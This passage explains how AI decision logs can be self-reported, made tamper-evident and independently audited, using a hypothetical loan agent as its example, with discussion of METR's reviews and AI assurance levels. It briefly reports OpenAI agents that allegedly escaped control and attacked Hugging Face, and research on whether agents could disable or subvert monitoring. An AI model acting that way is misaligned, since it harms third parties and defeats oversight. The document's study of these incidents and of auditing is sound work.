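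Developers also tend to understand their systems better than anyone else does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise. But the report also says government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims, so developers' expertise is an argument here for self-reporting with checks.

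Self-reporting also protects confidentiality, because a company can describe its records without handing over customers' data or trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish for such reasons, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can. The larger developers also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

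But a company can use the same discretion to leave out whatever embarrasses it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests, and that it admitted to investigators losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

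No court has tested these allegations yet, and the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But if the numbers are right, someone who read everything OpenAI had published would have known about roughly a third of the incidents at most, even if all of it was true. Even an honest company also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

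California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law, as well as any profits from the alleged violations. Those laws are not limited to catastrophic risk, so a business like the lender could in principle face a similar claim if it misled people in California.

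Conflicts of interest can also shape an honest self-report. Hollis works for a company that wants to sell its loans. Hollis might never sign a false statement, but could still decide that 400 records were enough, or list an awkward question under "not covered".

A self-report is usually enough when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, or when readers can check the important parts themselves. The applicant in record 0417302 can compare the $790 in monthly repayments with their own loan statements and start a dispute without an auditor. A supervisor who receives an urgent incident report can act on it at once and investigate afterwards.

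Whether the bank needs an audit depends on how much it is buying. For a trial purchase of fifty $8,000 loans, costing about $400,000, Hollis's declaration and the right to return the loans should be plenty. If the bank wants 25,000 such loans, at a cost of $200 million, faulty records could change their value by millions of dollars, and it should probably pay for an audit.

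## Making records hard to alter or drop unnoticed

The bank can't tell from Dana Hollis's declaration whether the loan records changed between May, when the agent made record 0417302, and July, when Hollis signed. The lender can largely fix this by making its log tamper-evident, which means storing it so that people can detect a later change or deletion. The techniques for this are cheap and well established. As long as someone outside the lender holds one small piece of data, they make it very hard to edit the file without getting caught, though they don't prevent the edit itself.

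### Fingerprints and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

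The lender's system would hash each record as soon as the agent finished it:

`h(i) = H(salt(i) || record(i))`

Here `H` is the hash function, `i` is the record's number and `||` joins two pieces of data end to end. The salt is a long random number that the lender stores with the record. Without it, an outsider who knew most of a record could guess the rest by hashing likely values until one matched.

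Separate hashes would not reveal that somebody had removed a record along with its hash, so the system also chains them. Each link combines the previous link with the new record's hash:

`c(i) = H(c(i−1) || h(i))`

If an employee edits record 0417302 in June, its hash changes, and so do all 582,699 links from there to the end of the quarter. But the employee could recompute them all, perhaps in about a second on an ordinary laptop. A chain kept only on the lender's computers is therefore weak protection against the lender itself. Someone outside the lender has to hold a later link, so that a rewritten chain will fail to match it.

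### Signatures and outside timestamps

The lender can sign the latest link, together with the number of records so far and the time:

`signature = Sign(private key, count || time || c(count))`

Only the lender holds the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature is good evidence that the log came from the lender, and makes it hard for the lender to disown the log later. But the lender could still rewrite the chain and sign the new version.

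To address this, the lender sends a hash of its signed link every night to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with its own key. The service sees only a hash, so it learns nothing about the applicants. If the lender does this at midnight on 12 May, it can't pass off a June edit as part of the May log unless the service agrees to backdate a timestamp.

The agent produced record 0417302 at 14:07, so with nightly timestamps the lender has almost ten hours to alter it undetected. Hourly timestamps would cut this to 53 minutes. If the lender instead hashed the whole quarter's records at once on 30 June, nobody could use the log to detect edits made before then.

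Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes a format for companies' records about their AI systems that uses all these techniques. It requires at least one timestamp a day and a copy of the log's latest link, kept in an archive that the log's operator does not run. A checker who cannot confirm the timestamp must not report the record as verified. This rule is sensible because, without the timestamp, the company is the only source for the dates.

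### Proving that one record is in the log

The applicant in record 0417302 might want proof that the lender's log contains that record. With a hash chain, the lender would have to supply the hashes of all 582,698 later records. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, reduces this to 20 hashes.

The lender starts with its 1,000,000 record hashes and hashes them two at a time:

`parent = H(left || right)`

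This gives 500,000 new hashes. Pairing those gives 250,000, and so on until only one is left, which is called the root. (Real systems also add a marker to each input, so that nobody can pass off a parent as a record.) It takes 20 rounds, because 2^19 is 524,288, which is too few, and 2^20 is 1,048,576:

`rounds = log2(1,000,000), rounded up = 20`

The lender publishes the root and sends the applicant the record, its salt and one hash for each round. The applicant's software then works upwards:

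| Step | The lender supplies the hash for | The combined hash now covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 0417301 | 0417301 to 0417302 |
| 2 | Records 0417303 to 0417304 | 0417301 to 0417304 |
| 3 | Records 0417297 to 0417300 | 0417297 to 0417304 |
| 4 | Records 0417305 to 0417312 | 0417297 to 0417312 |
| 5 to 18 | Larger and larger neighbouring groups | 0262145 to 0524288, after step 18 |
| 19 | Records 0000001 to 0262144 | 0000001 to 0524288 |
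| 20 | Records 0524289 to 1000000 | The whole log |

If the last result equals the published root, the record was in the log when the lender published the root. The applicant can check this without seeing anyone else's data. The 20 hashes take 640 bytes, and a log of 2,000,000 records would need only one more hash.

All readers need to see the same root. A dishonest lender could give the bank a root for the full log and the supervisor a root for a log with 3,000 fewer records, and each root would match its log. To prevent this, the root can be published where the lender can't change it later, or the bank and the supervisor can compare the roots they received.

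### Hiding or erasing part of a record

Loan records contain private data, and the bank doesn't need all of it. Reilly's solution is to hash each field of a record separately:

`commitment = H(name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value)`

The name is the field's label, such as "output", and `0x00` is a separator. The salt matters even more here than for a whole record, because without one anybody could hash "Approve" and "Decline" and see which matched. Separate hashes would let the lender show the bank an applicant's income and repayments, along with the salts for those two fields, while keeping the applicant's number hidden.

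This also helps with requests to erase personal data. The lender destroys the value and its salt but keeps the hash, so the rest of the log can still be verified. However, anyone who already received the value keeps it, and Reilly acknowledges that the law is unsettled on whether a lender can keep the hash and still meet a duty to erase.

### What a perfect log can still get wrong

A lender can do everything above correctly and still keep a false record. If the credit bureau returned $490 but a faulty tool passed on $790, the log will preserve the $790. It would also preserve incomes that a lender deliberately falsified. As Reilly puts it, "Registers cannot detect a determined liar". But they do keep the liar's false statement, signed and dated, which could be valuable in court.

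The log also contains only what somebody put into it. If a backup server handled 3,000 applications in April with logging switched off, it produced no records of them to hash.

The log also doesn't prove which model made a decision. The lender's software wrote the "3.2" in record 0417302, and the lender could have run a cheaper model and logged the same text.

Of the six claims the bank might read into "verified", tamper evidence therefore strongly supports integrity and gives some support to origin. It helps with completeness only by exposing deletions made after a timestamp. It does not support accuracy, reproducibility or soundness.

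The word "integrity" can mislead. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard for AI logs, defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness", which is much more than a hash chain can show. A lender that advertises "log integrity" should say whether it means that nobody changed the records or that the records are accurate and complete.

### Finding records that were never logged

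The simplest remedy for omissions is to number each application when it arrives, before it reaches the agent, so that a missing record leaves a gap in the sequence. If the logging software assigns the number afterwards, an application that bypasses the log leaves no gap. Numbering alone also doesn't reveal deletions from the end of the log. If the last 3,000 of 1,000,000 records are deleted, the remaining numbers still run without a gap. The signed count in each timestamp exposes such deletions, except for records made since the last timestamp.

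The lender controls its own intake system, so a better check uses records that someone else keeps for their own reasons. Suppose the agent makes one credit bureau lookup per application, and the bureau charges for each lookup. The bureau then has a reason to count every lookup, and it has no reason to help the lender hide anything. If its invoices for the quarter show 1,003,000 lookups and the log has 1,000,000 records, the lender has 3,000 lookups to explain. There may be an innocent explanation, such as repeated lookups after a connection failed.

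Matching individual reference numbers as well as totals is best, because the totals would still agree if the lender dropped 3,000 applications and logged 3,000 others twice. Using several sources is also better than using one, since the bureau's invoices would not include any application that the agent refused without a lookup. The mail company's count of letters or the model provider's bill might reveal those.

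Coverage also matters at large AI developers. For METR's October review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman examined how much of OpenAI's internal agents' work was monitored and whether the agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Reilly applies similar checks to a company's list of its AI systems. He recommends comparing the list with network traffic, supplier spending and the applications that staff log in to. He also says the company should publish a signed statement at least quarterly, giving the list's scope, how the company looks for unlisted systems and any gaps it knows about. The statement commits the company to specific claims that someone could disprove, although it doesn't find missing systems.

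### Using hardware to show which software ran

Hardware attestation is a partial answer to the question of which model made a decision. Some processors contain a secret key and a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot easily read. When a program starts there, the processor hashes the software and signs the hash. The lender would need to set this up so that the hash also covers the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

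`report = Sign(chip key, H(software || weights) || challenge || record key)`

The challenge is a fresh random number from whoever is checking, which stops the lender from reusing an old report. The record key is the public half of a new key pair that the program creates inside the protected memory. The program signs each decision record with the private half, which ties the record to the software the processor measured.

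The bank would then compare the hash with the one the agent's developer published for version 3.2. A match is decent evidence that version 3.2 produced the records with that signature.

Attestation has considerable limits. It identifies software but doesn't test that the software works, so a faulty lookup tool would pass. The processor also can't verify that the data fed into the program is true. The lender could run a second, unattested machine and leave that machine's decisions out of the log, so the completeness checks are still necessary.

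Many businesses also use models that run on another company's servers. If the lender's agent does this, the lender's processor can attest only to the software that sent each application, and the model provider would have to attest to its own machines. Finally, everyone has to trust the chip and its maker. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from this kind of protected memory, and a lender with its own servers has plenty of time and unsupervised physical access to try the same.

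### Proposals for a common format

Reilly's proposal, dated 16 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) is another, published four days earlier. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and both are individual submissions without IETF endorsement. Their "Network Working Group" heading is a convention and doesn't mean that any group has adopted them. Both expire in February 2027.

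Reilly's format covers a company's AI systems, not their individual decisions. The lender would make one entry for its loan agent, stating the agent's purpose, its model version and how closely people oversee it. It would add another whenever it changed the version, ran an evaluation or had an incident. Reilly prohibits prompts and outputs, even in hashed form, so the 1,000,000 decision records would need a separate log. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a July draft about trails of AI decisions, is closer to what the lender needs for that log.

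In Hillier's scheme, which resembles certification, an independent "issuing partner" compares a company's claims with its evidence in eight areas, including logging and incident response. Each area is rated Documented (at least 3 months of evidence), Operational (at least 6 months) or Adversarial-ready (at least 12 months). The overall level is normally the lowest of the eight. A hash of the result then goes on a public ledger.

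The hash would show whether anyone had altered the result, but an outsider would find it harder to check that the result was right. Hillier says that the same claims and evidence must always produce the same result, yet leaves the scoring method out of the draft. A bank with the draft and the lender's evidence could not work out the level itself. Hillier also says that the scheme does not address whether the AI systems are correct or safe.

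Reilly thinks the most likely failure of such schemes is that readers will take a verified register to mean that the AI system is well run. He tells software makers to avoid words such as "compliant", "approved" and "safe" when they display the results.

### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help with spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and letting operators monitor its use.

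Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. Developers that are financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for operators.

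None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as the lender's agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for standalone systems was 2 August 2026.

Even if the lender operated in the EU and the duties already applied, six months would be a short time to keep evidence about a 36-month loan. The three articles also don't require hash chains or outside timestamps, so a company could meet the minimum with logs that its own staff could edit without detection.

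Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. Voting on a draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), closed in February 2026. By June it had reached the final draft stage, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), while CEN's related European standard, then due for publication in May 2027, was a draft out for comment.

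On traceability, CEN's draft explains that under Article 12 an authority should be able to reconstruct from the logs whether the system was operating as the version the developer released. The draft would also require logs to be kept longer where a system could cause irreversible harm, so that they still exist when someone discovers the harm.

### Stating tamper evidence beside the tier

Tamper evidence doesn't move a record from one tier to another. An anonymous spreadsheet with a perfect hash chain is still unverified, because nobody is answerable for it. The lender's file remains self-reported however many timestamps it has. An auditor could also examine records in an ordinary database that anyone at the lender can edit. The lender should therefore state this property separately, for example:

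> Self-reported by the lender. Tamper-evident since 1 April 2026, with hourly outside timestamps. Matched against credit bureau invoices. No independent audit.

A bank buying $200 million of loans still needs the audit. Someone independent has to compare a sample of records with the bureau's files, investigate the unexplained lookups and judge the lender's explanations, none of which hashing can do. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight of AI comes too late unless it has both records made at the time and independent verification.

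Tamper evidence makes an audit more useful. An auditor who arrives in September can confirm that the records are the ones the lender timestamped in May, and can include the log's root in the signed conclusion. The bank buying the loans can then recompute the root from the file and salts the lender sends it, and check that it is relying on the same records the auditor examined.

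## Carrying out a third-party audit of the records

Before spending $200 million on 25,000 loans, the bank asks for an independent audit of the lender's log. The auditor starts in September 2026. By then the lender has finished searching for the lookup errors that Dana Hollis declared in July and has added corrections to 4,800 records.

### Agreeing the criteria and scope

The auditor, the lender and the bank write down the audit criteria before anyone looks at the data:

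- The incomes and repayments in each record match the replies from banks and credit bureaus, to within $10 a month.
- The decision in each record matches the letter that the applicant received.
- Every application that the agent decided has exactly one record.
- The lender ran its test of 500 made-up applications as it described, and reported every run.

Settling this early stops the lender from arguing in November that a $300 mismatch was never an error. It also stops the auditor from quietly dropping a test that gave an awkward result.

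Criteria are harder to write for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing these companies. Auditors have to assemble their own from laws, technical standards and each company's published commitments. They can also draw on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which gives guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

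The scope of an audit needs as much care as its criteria. An audit can be right about everything it covers and still mislead people about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The lender could cause one by offering version 3.2 for audit while a worse version handled phone applications, or by changing the agent's settings the week after the audit. The agent and the mail tool could each work properly alone but go wrong together if letters went out before corrections arrived. Or the auditor could find the public website secure but never check the internal database that holds the log.

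### Deciding how much error matters

No log of a million records is perfect, so the auditor has to know how much error would change the bank's decision. If 1% of the 25,000 loans were based on wrong data, that would be 250 loans, worth $2 million at $8,000 each. The bank decides it can accept this on a $200 million purchase and sets the limit for wrong records at 1%. It sets a stricter limit of 0.1% for missing records, because a lender has more reason to omit unfavourable records than favourable ones.

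Some errors are material even when there are few of them. If an employee falsified 20 records so that friends could borrow money, those records would make up only 0.002% of the log. But the bank might still withdraw, since someone who could falsify 20 records could probably falsify more. The parties therefore agree that any deliberate falsification is material.

A small difference can also matter near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been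 more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but the public wording made an uncertain question sound settled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

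### Getting access

The auditor needs to read the whole log, interview staff and run the agent on test applications. It also needs to get the credit bureau's replies from the bureau itself, with the lender's permission. If the lender supplied the copies, the auditor might only be comparing one altered file with another.

The log is full of private data, so the auditor might work at the lender's offices or on a computer the lender has locked down. Brundage and colleagues recommend arrangements like these for AI developers. They also want the auditor's tests hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to pass them. They think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion about whatever it could not see.

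Some developers now offer much more access than they used to. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wants outsiders to read its confidential safety evidence and publish their conclusions.

The terms of access matter as much as the amount. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. But METR let any participant leave silently until that participant had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then dropped out. METR disclosed this and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

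The bank should not accept a similar term. If the lender could cancel the audit without telling anyone, it would be most tempted to do so just after the auditor had found something.

### Testing the controls that produce the records

Controls are the routines that are supposed to keep the records accurate, such as limits on who can edit the database. The auditor can check only some of the records by hand, and the controls are the main reason to think the rest are similar.

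The auditor first follows one application from the website to the letter to learn which systems handle it. It then uses an ordinary staff account to try to alter a record in a copy of the log. It submits 20 dummy applications with known incomes and checks that all 20 appear correctly. It also confirms that the lender obtained an outside timestamp every hour from April to June.

The auditor then looks for periods when a control failed. Server records show that a backup machine took over for 40 minutes on 9 April with logging switched off. The auditor notes this gap and will return to it later. If it had found many such gaps, it would have planned a larger sample or told the bank that the log was not fit to audit.

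In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) also argue for examining how people build and run a system as well as its outputs. Their method uses interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, and a rubric that compares each stage of the work with good practice. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the evidence is still early because it comes from only two systems and six interviews.

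They call this wider exercise "assurance" and use "audit" for a check of outcomes after the event. Financial auditors routinely test controls too, so the lender's auditor can check both controls and outcomes and still call the work an audit.

### Tracing records to their sources

For record 0417302, the auditor asks the bureau what figure it returned on 12 May, and the bureau answers $790 a month. The auditor gets the applicant's statements from the bank, calculates an average income of $2,870, and compares the decision in the record with the mail company's copy of the letter. These checks would catch an altered or invented entry.

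To find missing records, the auditor works in the opposite direction, from the bureau's list of lookups to the log.

Software can do much of this without sampling. It can recompute every repayment ratio, find duplicates and compare the bureau's 1,003,000 lookup references with the log in minutes. Here, 2,939 of the 3,000 extra lookups are repeats after a dropped connection. The other 61 date from the 40 minutes when the backup machine was not logging.

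Auditors use sampling for checks that a person must do. If the bureau releases the contents of old replies only one at a time, and tracing a record takes 20 minutes, the auditor has time to check only a small part of the log.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a fraction `p` of the records are wrong and the auditor draws `n` at random, the chance that it sees no errors at all is:

`chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^n`

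With 1% of records wrong and 299 in the sample, this is:

`0.99^299 = 0.0495`

If an auditor traces a random sample of 299 records and finds them all correct, the auditor can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A log with a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no errors slightly less than 5% of the time. With 298 records, the chance would be just over 5%. Tracing the 299 records would take about 100 hours.

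| Error rate to rule out | Wrong records this would mean in 1,000,000 | Clean random records needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate number of records to sample. The size of the log hardly matters, and a sample of 299 records would work almost as well for 100 million decisions as for one million.

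If the true error rate were 0.5%, the auditor would still find no errors in a sample of 299 records about 22% of the time. A clean sample is therefore compatible with thousands of wrong records, though not with 10,000 or more.

If the auditor finds one error in its 299 records, it can no longer rule out an error rate of 1%. It would have needed 473 records to allow for one error and 628 to allow for two. The auditor has to choose the number of records in advance, because an auditor that keeps adding records until the result looks acceptable will sometimes pass a bad log. Hollis's staff found two errors in the 400 records they checked in July, which by the same calculation rules out only rates above about 1.6%.

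The auditor must also sample from the right group. An error rate just under 1% would allow almost 10,000 wrong records in the full log, and they could all concern the 25,000 loans that the bank is buying. That would make almost 40% of its purchase faulty. The auditor therefore draws another 299 records from those 25,000 alone.

Finally, the auditor has to generate the record numbers itself, and only after confirming that the log matches the timestamped root. A lender that knew the numbers beforehand could tidy up those records and leave the others alone.

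### Looking where falsification would pay

Random samples are good at measuring common errors and very bad at finding rare ones. Suppose that someone has falsified 20 of the 1,000,000 records. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

`1 − (1 − 300/1,000,000)^20 = 0.006`

That is about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of including a forged record, the auditor would have to trace about 139,000 records, which would take one person roughly 23 years. Even then, the forged record might not look wrong if the forger also had access to the supporting documents.

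The usual response is risk-based selection, in which the auditor works out who would gain from a false record and looks there. An employee who wanted to get a friend's loan approved would probably raise the income just enough to bring repayments under the 35% limit. Say the log contains 4,000 approvals with repayments between 34.5% and 35% of income. If all 20 false records are in that group, a sample of 300 from it has a much better chance:

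`1 − (1 − 300/4,000)^20 = 0.79`

With the same 100 hours of work, the auditor now has a 79% chance of reaching a false record instead of 0.6%. But this depends on guessing the motive correctly. If the employee invented 20 borrowers with comfortable incomes, the auditor would find none of them in this group.

Several guesses are therefore worth trying. The auditor could look at approved applicants who share a bank account, loans where the borrower missed the first payment, and records from the minutes around a logging failure. Some of these groups will be small enough to check in full.

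The auditor still needs the random samples. The records near the limit are not typical, so the bank could learn little about the whole log from their error rate. The random samples also cover records nobody thought to suspect, and a forger who has guessed the auditor's selection rules can't avoid them.

### Re-running evaluations

The lender told the bank that its agent had handled 485 of 500 made-up applications according to policy. The auditor can run the test again with the same agent version, settings and applications.

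Some variation between runs is normal, so a second run with 480 correct would be unremarkable. A run with 455 would be too far off to explain by chance, and the auditor would look for a changed setting or a different version of the agent.

A matching score doesn't show that the lender reported every run, so the auditor should also compare the model provider's bills with the runs the lender disclosed. If the lender paid for six runs and reported one, the auditor would want to see the other five. The auditor might also write 50 new applications, in case the original 500 were easy.

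Large developers run so many tests that an outsider can usually repeat only some of them. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten business days of access to the model and ran a small number of its own tests. METR called the assessment preliminary, which seems right. Labelling all 212 scores "third-party audited" because of this assessment would misrepresent METR's work.

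### Letting the auditee correct mistakes

Auditors make mistakes, so the lender should see a draft of the audit report. The lender then has ten working days to point out factual errors and must supply evidence for each one.

The lender asks for two changes. It shows that one of the 61 unlogged applications was an engineer's test, so the auditor changes the number to 60. It also asks the auditor to leave out the backup machine, because the incident was brief and might alarm the bank. The auditor refuses. The auditor keeps a list of both requests and its replies, so that a later reviewer can see what changed and why.

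METR has handled company review before publication in different ways. Anthropic could review and edit the text of the Mythos 5.1 summary before METR approved the final version. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor changes in response. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves. METR also admitted that it had held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships.

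METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is probably the best example to follow. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the company's report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The auditor's conclusion has to show how thorough the audit was. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements, provides for two levels of assurance, each with its own typical wording for the conclusion.

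| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Mostly questions to staff, analysis of totals and some testing | Tests of controls, larger samples and evidence from outside sources |
| Typical conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the records are not accurate, in all material respects." | "In our opinion, the records are accurate, in all material respects." |
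| What the auditor is telling the bank | It looked to a limited extent and found no sign of material error. | It gathered enough evidence to state that the records are right. |

The double negative in the limited version is deliberate. An auditor who has done little can truthfully say that nothing came to its attention, so the bank needs to read the description of the work as well as the conclusion. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either, and the standard doesn't set a percentage for either level of assurance. The 95% in the sampling arithmetic applies to one test, not the whole audit.

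One report can give different assurance on different claims. The lender's auditor has enough evidence for reasonable assurance that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong. It can't honestly offer the same for the claim that nobody falsified any, because 20 false records could easily have escaped it. It signs this:

> In our opinion, the lender's 1,000,000 decision records for April to June 2026, with corrections to 31 August, are accurate and complete in all material respects under the attached criteria, apart from the question of deliberate falsification. We found no errors in 299 random records from the full log or in 299 from the 25,000 loans for sale. The log omits 60 applications from 9 April. To look for falsification, we checked 300 approvals close to the policy limit and three other groups. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that anyone falsified a record, but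 our work would probably not have found a small number of false records elsewhere. We did not examine whether the bureaus' files are correct or whether the reasoning text reflects what drove each decision. This conclusion covers only version 3.2 of the agent.

If the auditor had found a serious problem in one area, it could have concluded that the records were accurate except in that area (a qualified conclusion). If the problems had been widespread, it would have concluded that the records were not accurate (an adverse conclusion). If the lender had withheld the evidence, the auditor could have declined to reach a conclusion.

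Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changes significantly. This matters more for a developer that updates its models every few weeks than for the lender, whose April records won't change.

### Four levels for frontier AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level involves more time and access than the one below it. The estimates of readiness date from January 2026.

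| Level | Duration | Access | Tests | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its normal software interface, with reasoning text; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to get past safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff across several departments | Re-runs of some company evaluations; checks that customers get the model the auditor examined; comparison of decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
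| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including chips and buildings, for several independent teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification tools themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

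The levels differ most in how much dishonesty by the company an audit can withstand. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. The two higher levels are designed to catch deception.

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
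| AAL-2 | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

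Brundage and colleagues' very rough guesses at the cost are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They intend AAL-4 for extreme cases, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

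These levels describe how well an auditor understands a whole company, so they don't correspond exactly to limited and reasonable assurance. The lender's auditor gave reasonable assurance on one log after a few weeks' work, but could say little about the lender's other systems. A frontier auditor could spend months at AAL-2 and still be unable to vouch for a test score it had not sampled.

### Whether the lowest level is an audit

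Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, but they include it because it gives better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. They cite METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as a recent example of work at this level. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material.

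When accountants give limited assurance on a company's financial statements, they call the work a review. They reserve "audit" for reasonable assurance, the more thorough kind, so a banker who sees "third-party audited" on an AI record is likely to assume it has reasonable assurance.

One option is to withhold the label from anything at AAL-1, which would protect that banker but put a month of competent outside testing in the same tier as a developer's press release. The other is to allow the label but require the assurance level beside it, as in "third-party audited, limited assurance". The second option seems better, provided that the auditor examined the record itself. Even an independent assessor has not audited a company's logs if they read only the company's summary of them.

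### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

No organisation appears to have announced an AAL-2 audit, although Brundage and colleagues expected such audits to be feasible by now. The closest candidate is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR describes as a "high-access assessment".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying staff surveys and internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

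The length of METR's work, the interviews and the internal data all fit AAL-2. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it was answering a question about the speed of research. An AAL-2 audit would instead check most or all of a company's case that its systems are safe, re-run some of the company's evaluations, and confirm that customers were using the models the auditor had examined.

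Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions don't affect METR's own understanding, but they prevent other experts from checking its reasoning from the published version. Brundage and colleagues expect the public to see only a summary of most audits.

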